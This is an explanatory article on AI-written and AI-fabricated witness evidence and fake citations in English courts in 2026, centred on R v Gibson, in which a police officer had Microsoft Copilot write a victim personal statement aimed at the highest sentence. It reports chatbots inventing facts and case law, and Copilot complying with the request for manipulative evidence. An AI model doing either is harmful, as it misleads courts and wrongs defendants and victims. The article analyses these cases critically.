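# AI-fabricated witness evidence in UK court proceedings in 2026

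## Witness evidence in UK courts

Witness evidence is what people tell a court about what they themselves saw, heard, said or did. Lawyers call these people witnesses of fact, to distinguish them from experts, who give opinions. In the United Kingdom, much of this evidence starts as a written statement, which the witness or somebody helping them writes and the witness signs. The judge reads the statement before hearing the witness speak, or instead of hearing them. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot can now produce such a statement in seconds. In November 2026, CNews reported that at least 25 UK court cases that year had involved material that AI had made up or written, including witness statements. Most of the rules that apply to those cases predate these chatbots.

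*United Kingdom*, a University of Oxford survey of AI in criminal justice, divides the UK into three legal systems: England and Wales, Scotland, and Northern Ireland. The rules below are those of England and Wales.

### How evidence reaches a court

In civil cases, where one party sues another, witnesses generally prove facts at trial by oral evidence in public, and at other hearings by written evidence, under *The Civil Procedure Rules 1998* (1998). In practice, a witness at a civil trial tells very little of the story aloud. Each side serves its witness statements on the other before trial, and when a witness comes to court, the statement stands as their evidence in chief, the account they give for the side that called them. The witness confirms the statement, and the opposing lawyer then begins cross-examination, questioning the witness to test their evidence. This may well be the first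 time the judge hears the witness speak unscripted. The lawyer can challenge any part of the statement, even one that nobody has yet mentioned in court. A witness who wants to add something needs the judge's permission, which the judge gives only for a good reason.

At hearings before trial, a party needs permission to cross-examine a witness. A statement can therefore help someone win an interim order without the witness being questioned about it.

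Criminal trials rely more on spoken evidence. In the Crown Court, which tries serious offences, the prosecutor normally questions the witness to draw out their account, and the defence then cross-examines. *From Verbal Account to Written Evidence* (Milne, Nunan and colleagues, 2022) notes that the written statement still informs the decision whether to pursue a case, and that witnesses are likely to use it later to refresh their memory.

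Civil and criminal courts also differ in who weighs the evidence. A civil judge nearly always sits alone and decides both the facts and the legal issues. In a Crown Court trial, the jury decides the facts, while the judge decides the legal issues and keeps the trial fair, as the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Criminal jurisdiction* explains. After a guilty verdict, the judge decides the sentence, according to the government's guide *Criminal courts*. When sentencing, the judge may consider a victim personal statement (VPS), the victim's account of how the crime affected them.

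This division of labour affects what a court can do about AI-written evidence. A judge who finds a statement suspiciously polished can say so in a reasoned judgment and give it less weight. Jurors give no reasons, so nobody can find out afterwards how a fluent account affected them. In jury trials, protection has to come earlier, from cross-examination and the judge's power to exclude evidence. Juries are also staying, because ministers dropped a plan for judges to hear some criminal trials alone, except in technical and lengthy fraud and financial cases (Ministry of Justice, *Justice reforms to be rolled out faster*, 2026).

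### What a written statement must contain

*The Civil Procedure Rules 1998* define a civil witness statement as a document signed by a person and containing "the evidence which that person would be allowed to give orally". Most of the detailed requirements follow from the statement's role as a substitute for oral evidence. The Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 32*, which supplements the rules, requires the statement to be in the first person and, "if practicable", in the witness's own words. The witness must separate what they know personally from what they have learned from others or believe, and must give the source of the latter.

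Witnesses must also describe how their statement was prepared. As of December 2025, the direction's examples were a face-to-face meeting, a telephone call and an interpreter. These are only examples, so on an ordinary reading a witness who used a chatbot to prepare a statement should disclose it, even though the direction doesn't mention chatbots.

A witness statement ends with a statement of truth. It begins "I believe that the facts stated in this witness statement are true" and warns that anyone who makes a false statement without an honest belief in it may face proceedings for contempt of court. The standard wording requires the witness to vouch for the facts, but not to say who chose the words. A judge may refuse to admit a witness statement that breaks the rules on form, and may disallow the cost of preparing it.

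The criminal equivalent is section 9 of the *Criminal Justice Act 1967*, which lets a court accept a written statement as if the witness had given it orally. The statement must appear to be signed by the witness. It must also include a declaration that it is true to the best of the witness's knowledge and belief, and that the witness knows wilful falsehood could lead to prosecution. The party relying on the statement must serve a copy on the other parties, who can agree to it or have at least seven days to object. If nobody objects, the statement is admitted, though the court can still order the witness to attend. If the witness cannot read, someone must read the statement to them and sign to confirm this, according to the Health and Safety Executive's guidance, *Written witness statements*.

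Section 9 of the Criminal Justice Act 1967 does not require a statement to be in the witness's own words. The main safeguard is the right to object, together with some restraint by prosecutors. The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance, *Admitting Evidence Under Sections 9 and 10 Criminal Justice Act 1967*, steers prosecutors towards using section 9 for evidence that is formal or unlikely to be disputed, such as a photographer's. If a witness is central, the prosecutor may do better to call them in person.

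The same guidance protects a witness's original wording. Only a prosecutor, never a police officer, should edit a statement. A prosecutor who strikes out a passage must leave it legible, and one who obtains a cleaned-up replacement must normally disclose the earlier version to the defence. When a chatbot rewrites a statement, there is no comparable record of the original wording unless someone keeps the first draft.

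### Who may hold the pen

A witness statement can be in the witness's "own words" even when someone else drafts it, as police officers and solicitors have long done. Dolan and Hill (2026), in *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal*, regard this as perfectly proper provided that the statement accurately reflects the witness's own uninfluenced evidence and stays within their factual account, without advocacy or unauthorised opinion. The witness must also read the draft, or hear it read, and then adopt it as true by signing it.

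Matthews (2022), a judge sitting in the High Court, took the same view when a claimant argued that a statement in the witness's own words could not be drafted by lawyers. He held that lawyers may draft the statement, but they must get the material by interviewing the witness with open questions and must, if practicable, use the witness's vocabulary. He thought it wrong to write in a formal style full of technical expressions "which the witness would never employ".

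The strictest version of the rules is Practice Direction 57AC, which covers trials in the Business and Property Courts, where much of the major commercial litigation is heard. Under the text published by the Ministry of Justice, the lawyer should keep a record of the interview and should not let the draft go beyond it. If something is missing, the lawyer should ask about it and let the witness answer, rather than propose content for the witness to approve. There should be few drafts, because repeated revisiting "may corrupt rather than improve recollection". The witness then signs a confirmation that the statement contains "only my personal knowledge and recollection, in my own words".

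A chatbot that returns a finished statement for approval does roughly what lawyers should not do under these rules. But the interview rules do not apply to litigants in person (people who conduct their own case without a lawyer), who have the most obvious reason to use a chatbot.

Human drafting is not especially accurate either. Milne and colleagues compared police statements with recorded interviews, detail by detail, in 15 real British cases, mostly thefts, in which officers had written the statement by hand. Every statement differed from what the witness had said, and the share of details that matched ranged from 19 to 87 per cent. Thirteen of the 15 contained details the witness had never mentioned, including the sentence "There were no obstructions to my view." A "few of the lads" became a "gang of youths". One statement said that the witness recalled a conversation they had been unable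 to hear.

All 15 witnesses had signed their statements. A sample this small, from only two police forces, cannot establish a national error rate, but it suggests that having witnesses read statements and sign them is a weak check on errors. Judges have noticed the same problem in civil cases. In a 2009 remark quoted by the barrister Exall, Judge Oliver-Jones said that witnesses often sign solicitors' drafts without properly considering whether they are accurate, and that people without lawyers quite often produce better statements than solicitors do.

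### JD Wetherspoon v Harris

Witness statements also contained argument before generative AI. The leading example is JD Wetherspoon v Harris, a 2013 High Court case. According to Maitland Chambers' *JD Wetherspoon PLC v Jason Harris & Ors (2013)*, the pub company had hired a firm to find it properties. It alleged that the firm had breached its duties in two deals, in which other companies bought the freeholds while Wetherspoon took only leases, and that a director of those companies had dishonestly assisted. The companies submitted a long statement from another director, Mr Goldberger, who had no involvement with them until eight years after the deals.

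Mr Goldberger's statement ran to 231 paragraphs, and the judge, Sir Terence Etherton, struck out all but six of them, according to Littleton Chambers (2015). His reasons, which Exall quotes at length, rest on the definition of a witness statement, which may contain only evidence the witness could give orally. In the witness box, Mr Goldberger could not have recited events he knew only from documents, made an advocate's submissions, or given an expert's opinion on the property market, for which the court had already refused permission. The judge called the offending parts "an abuse". He accepted that the rules were not "rigid statutes" and that a court might relax them in a suitable case, but he saw no reason to do so in this one.

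The ruling did not depend on any sentence being false, because an accurate witness statement can still be improper if it includes argument, which should come from a barrister. Sometimes only part of a sentence is improper. In the 2022 case, a property developer's claim against a planning authority, Matthews let the developer's witness say that the council had not replied to requests, but struck out the words calling this a "wholesale failure". Chatbots supply this sort of phrase when asked to make a statement persuasive.

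Dolan and Hill cite Wetherspoon in discussing a 2026 appeal over a victim personal statement that a police officer had Copilot write. They think the fault was the corruption of the evidence, and that AI was only the means. This seems right for that case. But a chatbot can also add facts that nobody involved has asserted, which Mr Goldberger's statement in Wetherspoon did not need to do.

### Why a chatbot adds things

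A chatbot runs on a language model, a program trained on an enormous body of text to predict how a passage continues. The user's request, or prompt, becomes the beginning of the passage. The model calculates a probability for each word or fragment of a word that might come next, selects one, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Further training pushes the answers towards what people find helpful. The model can do all this without any record of the event in question. If someone supplies three facts about a road accident and asks for a witness statement, the chatbot may return those facts along with details that usually accompany them in witness statements, such as a dry road, good light and a clear view. Some of these added details may be true. False content that an AI system presents as fact is called a hallucination, and it reads like the rest of the answer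 because the same process produced it.

Developers have reduced the problem, partly by connecting chatbots to search engines, and a user can help by telling the chatbot to leave gaps where information is missing. Search helps with public facts but not with what a bystander saw at a junction, which exists only in the bystander's memory, so the witness has to catch the mistake. The police officer who wrote that the view was unobstructed made much the same type of error, although the officer, unlike a chatbot, had met the witness. Milne and colleagues suggest that officers may fill in or reshape details to fit their idea of a good statement.

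### Four different problems

Press reports often conflate four things that raise quite different legal questions. An imaginary collision between a van and a cyclist illustrates the differences.

Invented facts are details that no witness supplied. For example, a bystander tells a chatbot that a van hit a cyclist outside the bank, and the chatbot writes a statement that says the van jumped a red light. If the bystander never saw the lights but signs the statement, the evidence itself is wrong. Whether the bystander is punished depends largely on whether they honestly believed what they signed, but the court may be misled either way.

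Using AI to rewrite a true account is different from using it to fabricate one. Another bystander types, "He came round quick and hit her." The signed statement reads, "The vehicle negotiated the corner at considerable speed, with devastating consequences." The event is the same, but the statement is no longer in the witness's own words and now contains argument. In the bystander's defence, they may be dyslexic or unused to formal English, and a solicitor would have given them similar help. Probably no one would object if the chatbot had only corrected the spelling. But "considerable speed" is a little stronger than "quick", and the original wording would be more useful to a judge trying to work out how fast the van was going.

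Evidence rehearsed with a chatbot may leave no AI text in the court file. For example, a week before trial, a witness might have a chatbot play the opposing barrister and improve her answers. She may have told the police that she thought a van was speeding, but be certain of it by the time she gives evidence. English law forbids witness coaching, which means training or rehearsing a witness in what to say, but allows witness familiarisation, which means explaining how a court works without discussing the evidence. A judge cannot fix the problem by striking out paragraphs, because the rehearsal has changed the witness's testimony and possibly her memory.

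An authority is a case or statute that a party cites to show what the law is. A fictitious authority is one that does not exist, and citing it is not giving evidence. The cyclist, suing without a lawyer, asks a chatbot for cases about vans in cycle lanes. Her written argument relies on "Harlow v Benton Haulage [2017]", which no court ever decided. Citations follow a regular pattern, so a language model can easily produce a convincing one, but the other side can look it up and find nothing. The University of Oxford noted that by September 2025 the courts had already ruled on a number of "hallucination" cases. Her case could easily end up in a tally of AI misuse in court, even if everything she said about the accident was true.

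## What the count of 25 cases covers

The Russian technology news site CNews published *В Великобритании идут десятки судов с выдуманными нейросетями законами и показаниями свидетелей* (roughly, "Dozens of trials under way in Britain with AI-invented laws and witness testimony") on 27 November 2026. CNews reports in the opening lines that people had used data invented by AI in at least 25 court cases that year. It blames litigants in person, police officers, lawyers and even an acting senior prosecutor.

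CNews credits the count to a journalistic investigation that the Guardian had reported. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's story, identifies the investigators as the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a non-profit newsroom in London. The Bureau searched published judgments, in which judges explain their rulings, and shared the results with the Guardian, which published them on 26 November. *Поліцейський з Англії попросив ШІ написати показання так, щоб суддя заплакав* (2026), from the Ukrainian legal newspaper Закон і Бізнес, gives the same origin.

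The count of 25 cases covers only England and Wales. CNews says this correctly in the body of its article, but the headline refers to Britain, so readers could easily think the cases come from the whole UK.

The description of the cases also became more dramatic as the story travelled. Bot Mutiny's summary describes them as affected by "undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools". Novinky.cz's Czech report, *Soudní procesy v ohrožení* (2026), gives a similar description in its introduction, but its headline is about AI falsifying evidence, laws and judgments. CNews refers to invented data throughout. These are different claims, because a person can use a chatbot without telling the court and still submit nothing false. The case that CNews describes at most length, in which a police officer had Microsoft Copilot write a victim personal statement, is a poor example of invented data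 because, as Dolan and Hill note, the statement drew on what the victim had said in her interview.

Nor were the trials necessarily "under way". The Bureau worked from judgments, so in every case a judge had already decided something.

### How many of the cases concern witnesses

Bot Mutiny describes five cases, but only R v Gibson, the appeal over the statement that Copilot wrote, is about witness evidence. Bot Mutiny relied on the Guardian's account and did not review the judgments.

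The other four cases involve fictitious law. In a High Court dispute between tax lawyers, the judge objected to references to cases that did not exist. This is probably the £8 million claim that a barrister brought against the tax commentator Dan Neidle. *Fake law* (2026), by Good Law Project, a campaign group that took Neidle's side, reported that the barrister had relied on fake cases from ChatGPT. In a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister built an argument on a ruling that AI had invented and attributed to a senior judge. In an insolvency case, a junior solicitor quoted a fictitious statute, and the judge examined the chat logs to see where it had come from. In the fourth case, a prosecutor relied on a fictitious authority.

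That leaves at least 20 cases. Neither Bot Mutiny nor Закон і Бізнес lists them, and without their names nobody can read the judgments to find out how many of the 25 concern witness evidence. Gibson is probably not the only one, since the Guardian's summary refers to AI-generated witness statements in the plural. But one in five is not a reliable estimate of the proportion, because newspapers choose the cases that make the best stories, such as that of a police officer who asked a chatbot to make a judge weep.

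At least two other English cases from 2026 seem to qualify. Reed Smith's *(A)I believe that the facts stated in this witness statement are true* discusses Godwin v Godwin, an April judgment about witness statements prepared with ChatGPT. *UK trial halts over witness’ AI use* (So, 2026) reports on a complainant who prepared for court with AI-generated documents, apparently in R v FGD. The Bureau may have counted both, one or neither.

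### A fictitious authority in R (LYC) v DPP

The prosecutor's case is R (LYC) v DPP, which the High Court decided on 29 October 2026. It shows that a case in this sort of count can be very different from one of fabricated testimony, even when it involves a witness statement.

LYC is a 14-year-old boy whom the press may not identify. Police arrested him in April 2024 over something he allegedly did when he was 11, and the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) decided in October 2025 to charge him. His solicitors asked for a review. On 21 April 2026 a senior Crown prosecutor decided to continue the prosecution and made a written record of her decision. The boy challenged the decision by judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body has acted lawfully.

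The CPS disclosed the prosecutor's record on 7 October, less than two weeks before the hearing. According to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026), the boy's lawyers then found that the record referred three times to R v J, a supposed 2024 Court of Appeal decision that did not exist. The citation might have aroused suspicion earlier, because it gave R v J the number 3529 among the court's criminal judgments for that year. These numbers run in sequence, and Gibson, decided in late September 2026, was only number 1302 of its year.

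The prosecutor then said in a witness statement dated 15 October that the citation was an error and that she had meant R v JTB, a real House of Lords decision from 2009. The boy's lawyers answered that the propositions she had attributed to "R v J" were not in R v JTB either, contradicted CPS guidance and were wrong in law.

The judges acknowledged the criticisms of her statement and wrote, "This was unsatisfactory", but they dismissed the boy's challenge. Rose (2026) explains in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* that his barrister had accepted that the real question was whether the principles in the record were wrong, wherever they came from. The barrister also accepted that several were uncontroversial, and the judges rejected her criticisms of the others.

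Neither Bot Mutiny nor Rose suggests that AI wrote the prosecutor's witness statement. It was her own evidence about how a mistake had happened, and it did not satisfy the court. The fictitious authority was a mistake about the law in an internal CPS document, and nobody offered it as evidence of what the boy did.

The judgment doesn't mention AI. The connection comes from the Guardian, which understood that the false citation had appeared in an AI-generated response to an internet search. The CPS said the error arose from legal research on the internet. If the Bureau counted LYC, as CNews's reference to a prosecutor suggests, it must have relied on something other than the judgment to link the case to AI.

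The CPS had already admitted earlier in 2026 that one of its lawyers cited nonexistent authorities in an extradition case. LawFuel's *Prosecution Lawyers to Apologise for Robot-Written Legal Submissions* (2026) puts the number of fake cases at two. According to Rose, the errors were discovered before the hearing and did not affect the result.

### Matthew Lee's tracker

Matthew Lee, a barrister at Doughty Street Chambers in London, keeps the best-known British count of cases in which somebody cited a false authority. When he wrote about the first of them in February 2025, he knew of two or three in the UK. His chambers published his list of 12 in August 2025. *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (Lee, 2026) reported 76 entries by 3 September 2026, and *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) announced the hundredth on 28 October. The list had reached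 101 by early November.

Lee's total is four times the Bureau's, although he published it a month earlier. This is only partly because he started counting in 2025, whereas the Bureau's figure is for 2026 alone. He must have added his last 62 entries during 2026, because Doughty Street Chambers' *38 UK cases involving hallucinations*, in which he discusses his thirty-eighth case, quotes a remark from the World Economic Forum's 2026 meeting. Some of those entries may concern older judgments that he had only just found, but probably not enough to bring the number down to 25.

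A more important difference may be that Lee includes tribunals, which are less formal than courts and specialise in particular kinds of dispute, such as employment or immigration. By his provisional count, 24 of the 100 entries come from the Employment Tribunal, 21 from the First-tier Tribunal and 16 from the Upper Tribunal. Another seven concern the Intellectual Property Office. One entry is a disciplinary case in which a tribunal struck a foreign lawyer off the register after he submitted nonexistent cases, then used AI again after the first errors were discovered.

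Reporting on the Bureau's search refers to "court cases" without explaining whether tribunals count. If the Bureau left them out, most of the gap between its total and Lee's disappears, because only 26 of Lee's entries come from the High Court, the County Court, the Family Court and the Court of Appeal. However, 26 is probably close to the Bureau's 25 by coincidence, since the two counts cover different periods and subjects.

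Lee's criteria for inclusion are also broad. His collection includes confirmed, suspected and disputed AI errors, together with related false citations, and he warns that an entry does not establish that anyone used AI or behaved dishonestly. False citations can also result from people misremembering or miscopying them, as happened long before chatbots. Lee counts research entries, which are not necessarily separate judgments.

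Lee's tracker mainly records false citations. Gibson, which concerned the wording of a victim's statement, would not obviously belong on it, so the Bureau's 25 cases cannot simply be treated as a subset of Lee's 100. Adding the two totals would probably count many cases twice.

The main international database, kept by Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, also covers decisions in cases where generative AI produced false content, "typically fake citations". *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that it had passed 2,000 decisions by November 2026. That total is good evidence that courts around the world have a problem with fictitious authorities, but weak evidence about testimony.

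Lee attributes 64 per cent of the entries to litigants in person, a category that includes lawyers representing themselves and companies without a lawyer. Lawyers and their firms account for 18 per cent, and the rest are mixed or unclear. He cautions against reading these percentages as comparative error rates. Litigants in person may well be more likely to cite a fake case, but they could also account for most of the entries simply because they bring more of the cases in the tribunals he covers.

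The tracker's growth rate is no better a measure of misuse. Lee added 24 entries in the eight weeks to 28 October, but he numbers cases as he finds them, and readers send him judgments. As the tracker becomes better known, it will probably grow faster even if misuse does not.

### Scotland and Northern Ireland

Lee's tracker covers Scotland, unlike the Bureau's figure. It has two entries from the Sheriff Appeal Court, one from the Sheriff Court and one from the Scottish tax tribunal, in a property company's dispute with Revenue Scotland. Some of the employment entries are also Scottish. Lee records these as confirmed or suspected AI errors or false citations, so they don't show that AI-written witness statements have reached Scottish courts.

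His October breakdown doesn't identify any court as Northern Irish. It may still include Northern Irish cases, because its general labels could cover Northern Ireland's High Court, county courts and Court of Appeal.

### What a search of judgments misses

A search like the Bureau's can find a case only if a judge gave a judgment, somebody published it, and it contains enough to connect the case with AI. Many cases end without a judgment, most obviously when the parties settle. If a claimant's witness statement turns out to have been written by a chatbot, that is a reason to settle quickly.

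Criminal trials are another gap in the count, because juries give no reasons for their verdicts. The Court of Appeal wrote about the officer's prompt in Gibson only because the offender sought permission to appeal against his sentence and complained about the use of AI.

Many lower-court decisions also remain unpublished, which is why Lee told the Guardian that his entries might be the "tip of the iceberg". In September, he knew of one incident only from a Guardian report because he could not find the judgment. Even published judgments may lack detail. Lee quotes a tribunal decision that deliberately omitted the names of the suspected fake cases, in case a language model picked them up from the website and repeated them.

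Published judgments also leave out AI use that nobody notices. This affects witness evidence far more than citations, which the other side can look up. If a witness signs a chatbot's version of events and stands by it in cross-examination, the judge may have no reason to mention AI. Published judgments therefore probably understate the share of AI problems that involve witnesses, though nobody knows by how much.

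The Bureau's definition may also leave out documents that are accurate and openly written with AI but still waste a judge's time. Brett Dixon, president of the Law Society, which represents solicitors, told the Guardian that courts now receive "a rambling 60 pages from a commercial AI" where a lawyer would have written three.

For these reasons, "at least 25" is a minimum. It covers AI problems of all kinds, so it does not show that courts found fabricated witness evidence in at least 25 cases. It also cannot be converted into a rate, because the coverage does not give the number of judgments the Bureau searched. Even with that number, the result would be the share of published judgments with a known AI problem, which could be very different from the share of witness statements that a chatbot helped to write.

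## The victim statement a police officer had Copilot write

The clearest example of AI-written witness evidence in the Bureau's count is R v Jerome Gibson [2026] EWCA Crim 1302, which the Court of Appeal decided on 22 September 2026. A police officer gave Microsoft Copilot the transcript of a victim's interview and had it write her victim personal statement (VPS), telling it to aim for the highest sentence. The prosecution then relied on the statement in court. The appeal judges condemned the officer's conduct but did not shorten Gibson's sentence.

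### The attack and the guilty pleas

West Bridgford Wire's *Abuser who forced ex-partner to flee on to roof with baby* almost certainly describes the same case. On 8 May 2024 Gibson went to a house in Langwith Junction, a Derbyshire village near the Nottinghamshire border, where his former partner was staying with a friend. He forced his way in by kicking the door and using a shovel, then picked up a kitchen knife. The woman escaped on to a roof with her baby.

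Dolan and Hill report that Gibson pleaded guilty to inflicting grievous bodily harm (GBH, meaning really serious injury), threatening with a bladed article, and two counts of damaging property. The judge at Nottingham Crown Court sentenced him to 44 months in prison. Bot Mutiny, following the Guardian, gives the sentence as four years.

When a defendant pleads guilty, the victim doesn't normally go into the witness box. The judge learns about her mostly from documents and the prosecutor, so a VPS may be the only part of the case presented as her speaking to the judge in her own words.

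### What a victim personal statement may contain

A VPS can cover injuries, fear, lost sleep, lost earnings or a house move. In R v Perkins (2013), the leading decision on how courts should treat these statements, the Court of Appeal held that victims must decide for themselves whether to make one, without pressure either way. It also held that a VPS is evidence, so it must be a formal witness statement, and the prosecution must serve it early enough for the defence to object. The defence can challenge its contents, if necessary by cross-examining the victim.

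Perkins also ruled out including the victim's opinion of what the sentence should be. The Criminal Practice Directions, which supplement the rules of criminal procedure, tell judges to ignore any such opinion that a statement includes. Judges should take the crime's effects on the victim into account as far as they think appropriate. They may infer some effects from the nature of the offence but must not assume others without evidence.

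If Gibson's victim had written "please give him the maximum", the judge would have had to disregard it. The officer sought the same result indirectly, with a statement designed to make the judge want to pass a long sentence.

The right to cross-examine offers little protection here. A defence barrister who asks a frightened victim how frightened she really was may do the client more harm than good. In most cases the statement will go to the judge unchallenged, and its accuracy will depend on whoever wrote it down.

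### The instructions to Copilot

The officer uploaded the interview transcript and asked Copilot for "the most impactful victim personal statement possible". He asked for it to focus on the knife offence but also include "the abuse as a whole", and said it had to meet "the higher harm category for sentencing". He then quoted from the sentencing guideline and told Copilot that the goal was the highest sentence and a statement that would make a judge weep.

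The harm category affects how long a sentence the judge gives. The Sentencing Council, an independent public body, publishes a guideline for each common offence, and most of them work like a grid. The judge assesses the offender's culpability (roughly, how blameworthy they were) and the harm they caused, which together give a starting point and a range. The judge then adjusts for anything that makes the offence more or less serious, and reduces the sentence for a guilty plea. In the guideline for inflicting GBH, an offender with high culpability starts at two years in the lowest of the three harm categories, three years in the middle one and four in the highest.

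The officer may have been quoting a different guideline, the one for threats with a weapon. It has only two harm categories, which would fit his phrase "the higher", and a case belongs in the upper one if the threat caused serious alarm or distress. A doctor can give evidence about a broken bone, but the evidence of distress is largely the victim's own account, so under that guideline a more harrowing VPS could move a case into the upper category.

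In a proper VPS, the victim describes the effects of the crime and the judge decides which category they fit. The officer started with the category and asked Copilot for effects to match. Even if every sentence it produced had been true, he would have been using it to select and phrase the victim's experience to satisfy a legal test.

The request to include "the abuse as a whole" is a separate problem, because none of Gibson's four offences covered the whole relationship, as controlling or coercive behaviour would have. A judge can treat a history of violence towards the victim as making an offence more serious, but cannot punish an offender for separate crimes that he has not admitted and that nobody has proved. West Bridgford Wire reports that the victim told the court about a campaign of abuse in which Gibson regularly assaulted her, controlled what she wore and whom she saw, and sent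 her sexually abusive messages. After guilty pleas, a victim usually tells the court such things through a VPS, so the newspaper may have printed, in good faith, Copilot's summary of her interview as her own words to the judge.

In the original prompt, the officer asks for the highest sentence, but CNews's Russian translation has him asking for the "harshest" and most heart-rending statement. This loses the most serious part of the prompt, since seeking the highest sentence is much worse than wanting a strongly worded document.

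### Why the appeal failed

Gibson sought permission to appeal against his sentence, partly on the ground that the prosecution had relied on an AI-written victim personal statement. The Court of Appeal agreed that nobody should have used it. But an appeal against sentence is about whether the sentence was wrong, usually because it was manifestly excessive. Police misconduct does not entitle an offender to a shorter sentence unless it affected the result.

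The court therefore had to decide whether the statement had lengthened the 44-month sentence. According to Dolan and Hill, it noted that the text drew on the interview but read very much like rhetoric or advocacy. The sentencing judge had apparently recognised this at the time and had taken from the statement only that Gibson wore a balaclava and that the woman feared he intended to kill her. She had said both in her interview, and the court was satisfied that Copilot had not made them up. It concluded that the statement had not increased the sentence.

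This seems a fair result for Gibson. He had admitted the offences, and a reduction would have rewarded him for something the officer did, at the expense of a woman who, as far as anyone has reported, had done nothing wrong. The result also suggests that having Copilot write her statement was pointless. "I thought he was going to kill me" is about as strong as evidence of alarm and distress can be, and she had said as much to the police without Copilot.

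As a method for dealing with the next case, though, the court's reasoning is fragile, because it needed a transcript and a sceptical judge.

Without the transcript, nobody except the victim could have told which details came from her and which Copilot had added. Police often record interviews with victims of violence, but an officer may take a VPS by telephone or in someone's home and keep only the finished text. The victim could still say what was true if asked, but by then she might have read the statement several times, which could have affected her memory.

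Milne and colleagues could find the errors in handwritten police statements only because they had recordings of the interviews. A Mr McLean also needed recordings to find errors, and compared 16 taped conversations with the statements that followed. The Law Gazette reported that in four of the statements, the officer had written the direct opposite of something the witness said.

A complete transcript can show that the balaclava came up in the interview, but not what the victim would have chosen to put in a VPS. Police interview a victim mainly to find out what happened. A VPS is about what happened to her afterwards, and she may want to revise it as the sentencing hearing approaches. If she had moved house or stopped working since the interview, Copilot's statement could not have included it. The appeal dealt with whether the statement had been unfair to Gibson. The statement may also have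 been unfair to the victim, by taking away her one opportunity to tell the judge about her life since the attack.

The other safeguard was the judge, whose task was easier because the officer had asked for a tear-jerker and seems to have got one. A more careful officer could have asked for short, plain sentences, a little hesitation and one or two homely details. The result would have looked much more like a real VPS, and a judge would have had no obvious reason to distrust it. The Gibson judgment is therefore reassuring about bad AI-written statements, but it is little evidence of how courts would handle good ones.

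A judge can list the facts that counted towards a sentence, but nobody can measure how much a moving statement contributed to it. The Court of Appeal trusts experienced judges to put such material out of their minds. That may be reasonable, since they read upsetting documents every week, but their reasons can't prove that they did so.

An American court took the emotional effect more seriously. Relatives of Christopher Pelkey, who was killed in 2021, used AI to make a video in which his likeness spoke at the sentencing of the man responsible. An Arizona court later threw out the sentence, according to CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video*. The court said that the video carried "undue emotional weight" (Gault, 2026, *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*). Pelkey's family had concealed nothing, since everybody in the courtroom knew he could not have recorded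 the video. The Nottingham statement was much more deceptive, yet that sentence survived, most likely because the statement did not move the judge as the Arizona video had. On this approach, what matters to the offender is how the material affected the sentence, even if everyone knew it was made with AI.

### Whether the victim signed it, and how the defence found out

Neither Dolan and Hill nor Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian story reports whether Gibson's victim read Copilot's draft, changed it or signed it.

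If the victim never saw the statement, it was a police document with her name on it, not a victim personal statement. If she did sign it, the usual declaration would have exposed her to a risk of prosecution that she may not have understood. A victim who depends on an officer for protection is also badly placed to tell him that his draft doesn't sound like her.

It is also unclear how the officer's prompts reached Gibson's lawyers. The statement might have made them suspicious, but they could not have learned the wording of his prompts from it. The prompts most likely came from the prosecution, whose duty to disclose material that might help the defence continues while an appeal is pending. Somebody in the police would first have had to find them, probably in the officer's Copilot history.

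The case is so clear because of those prompts. An officer writing the saddest statement he could by hand would leave no record of his aim, but this one had to type his aim into Copilot. If he had deleted the conversation, or if the software had kept no history, the appeal judges would have had only a florid statement and perhaps a suspicion, and the officer could have said that he had merely tidied up the victim's words.

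### Whether the fault was the officer's or the software's

The Court of Appeal called the officer's use of AI "deplorable". It said the police must never produce a witness statement "in this way", and that nobody should rely on such a statement in a criminal case.

The barristers Dolan and Hill agree with the condemnation but blame the officer, not the software, as they do in their comparison with Wetherspoon. They say it is wholly unacceptable in any kind of court to use generative AI to create a witness statement "with the purpose of influencing the proceedings". They also accept that AI, properly used, can save time.

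The disagreement, if there is one, is about what the judges meant by "in this way". Suppose another officer uploads a victim's interview transcript to a chatbot and asks for a first draft in her own words, with nothing added. He takes the draft to her, and she corrects and signs it. On a narrow reading of the judgment he has done nothing wrong, because he was not trying to manipulate anyone, but a broad reading would prohibit what he did because he had a chatbot write a witness statement from an interview.

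The narrow reading fits the facts better. The officer had stated his purpose in the prompt, and the court did not need to decide anything about a more honest officer. A constable could have produced the same sort of statement without software, and it would have been just as improper.

But the software mattered, because Copilot made it easy to produce a page of prose that could make a judge cry. Most police officers would struggle to write one, and few would have the time. Copilot also produced the statement even though the officer openly told it that this was evidence in a criminal case and that the aim was a longer sentence.

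AI can also introduce false details when nobody intends to mislead anyone. TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026) recalls a Utah police report that stated an officer had turned into a frog, because the AI program that drafted it had picked up the sound of a Disney film playing in the background. A human noticed that error before the report was submitted, but an invented detail about a victim's nightmares would be much harder to spot.

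The broad reading is therefore probably the safer working rule for police officers, at least for a VPS. The statement exists so that a judge can hear from the victim, and an officer who lets a chatbot choose the victim's words to save half an hour undermines that purpose.

### The investigation in Derbyshire

By the time of the appeal, the officer's force had taken him off frontline duties. He was under investigation over his conduct in this case and others, according to Dolan and Hill, who name neither him nor his force.

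Derbyshire Constabulary had announced a very similar case three months earlier. Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* (2026), published on 15 June, reported that the force had removed an officer from frontline duties and was investigating an allegation of perverting the course of justice. The officer had allegedly used AI systems "to create evidential material in a number of cases". The force had made no arrests and did not identify the officer, their role or the cases.

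This is probably the officer from the Gibson case. The attack took place in Derbyshire, so Derbyshire's force would normally have investigated it. In both accounts, the officer had left frontline duties and faced questions about several cases, which would be quite a coincidence if they were different people. But the evidence is circumstantial. Gibson was sentenced in Nottingham, forces near a county border sometimes handle each other's cases, and officers are often removed from frontline duties during serious police inquiries. Nobody should report the connection as fact unless the force or a court confirms it.

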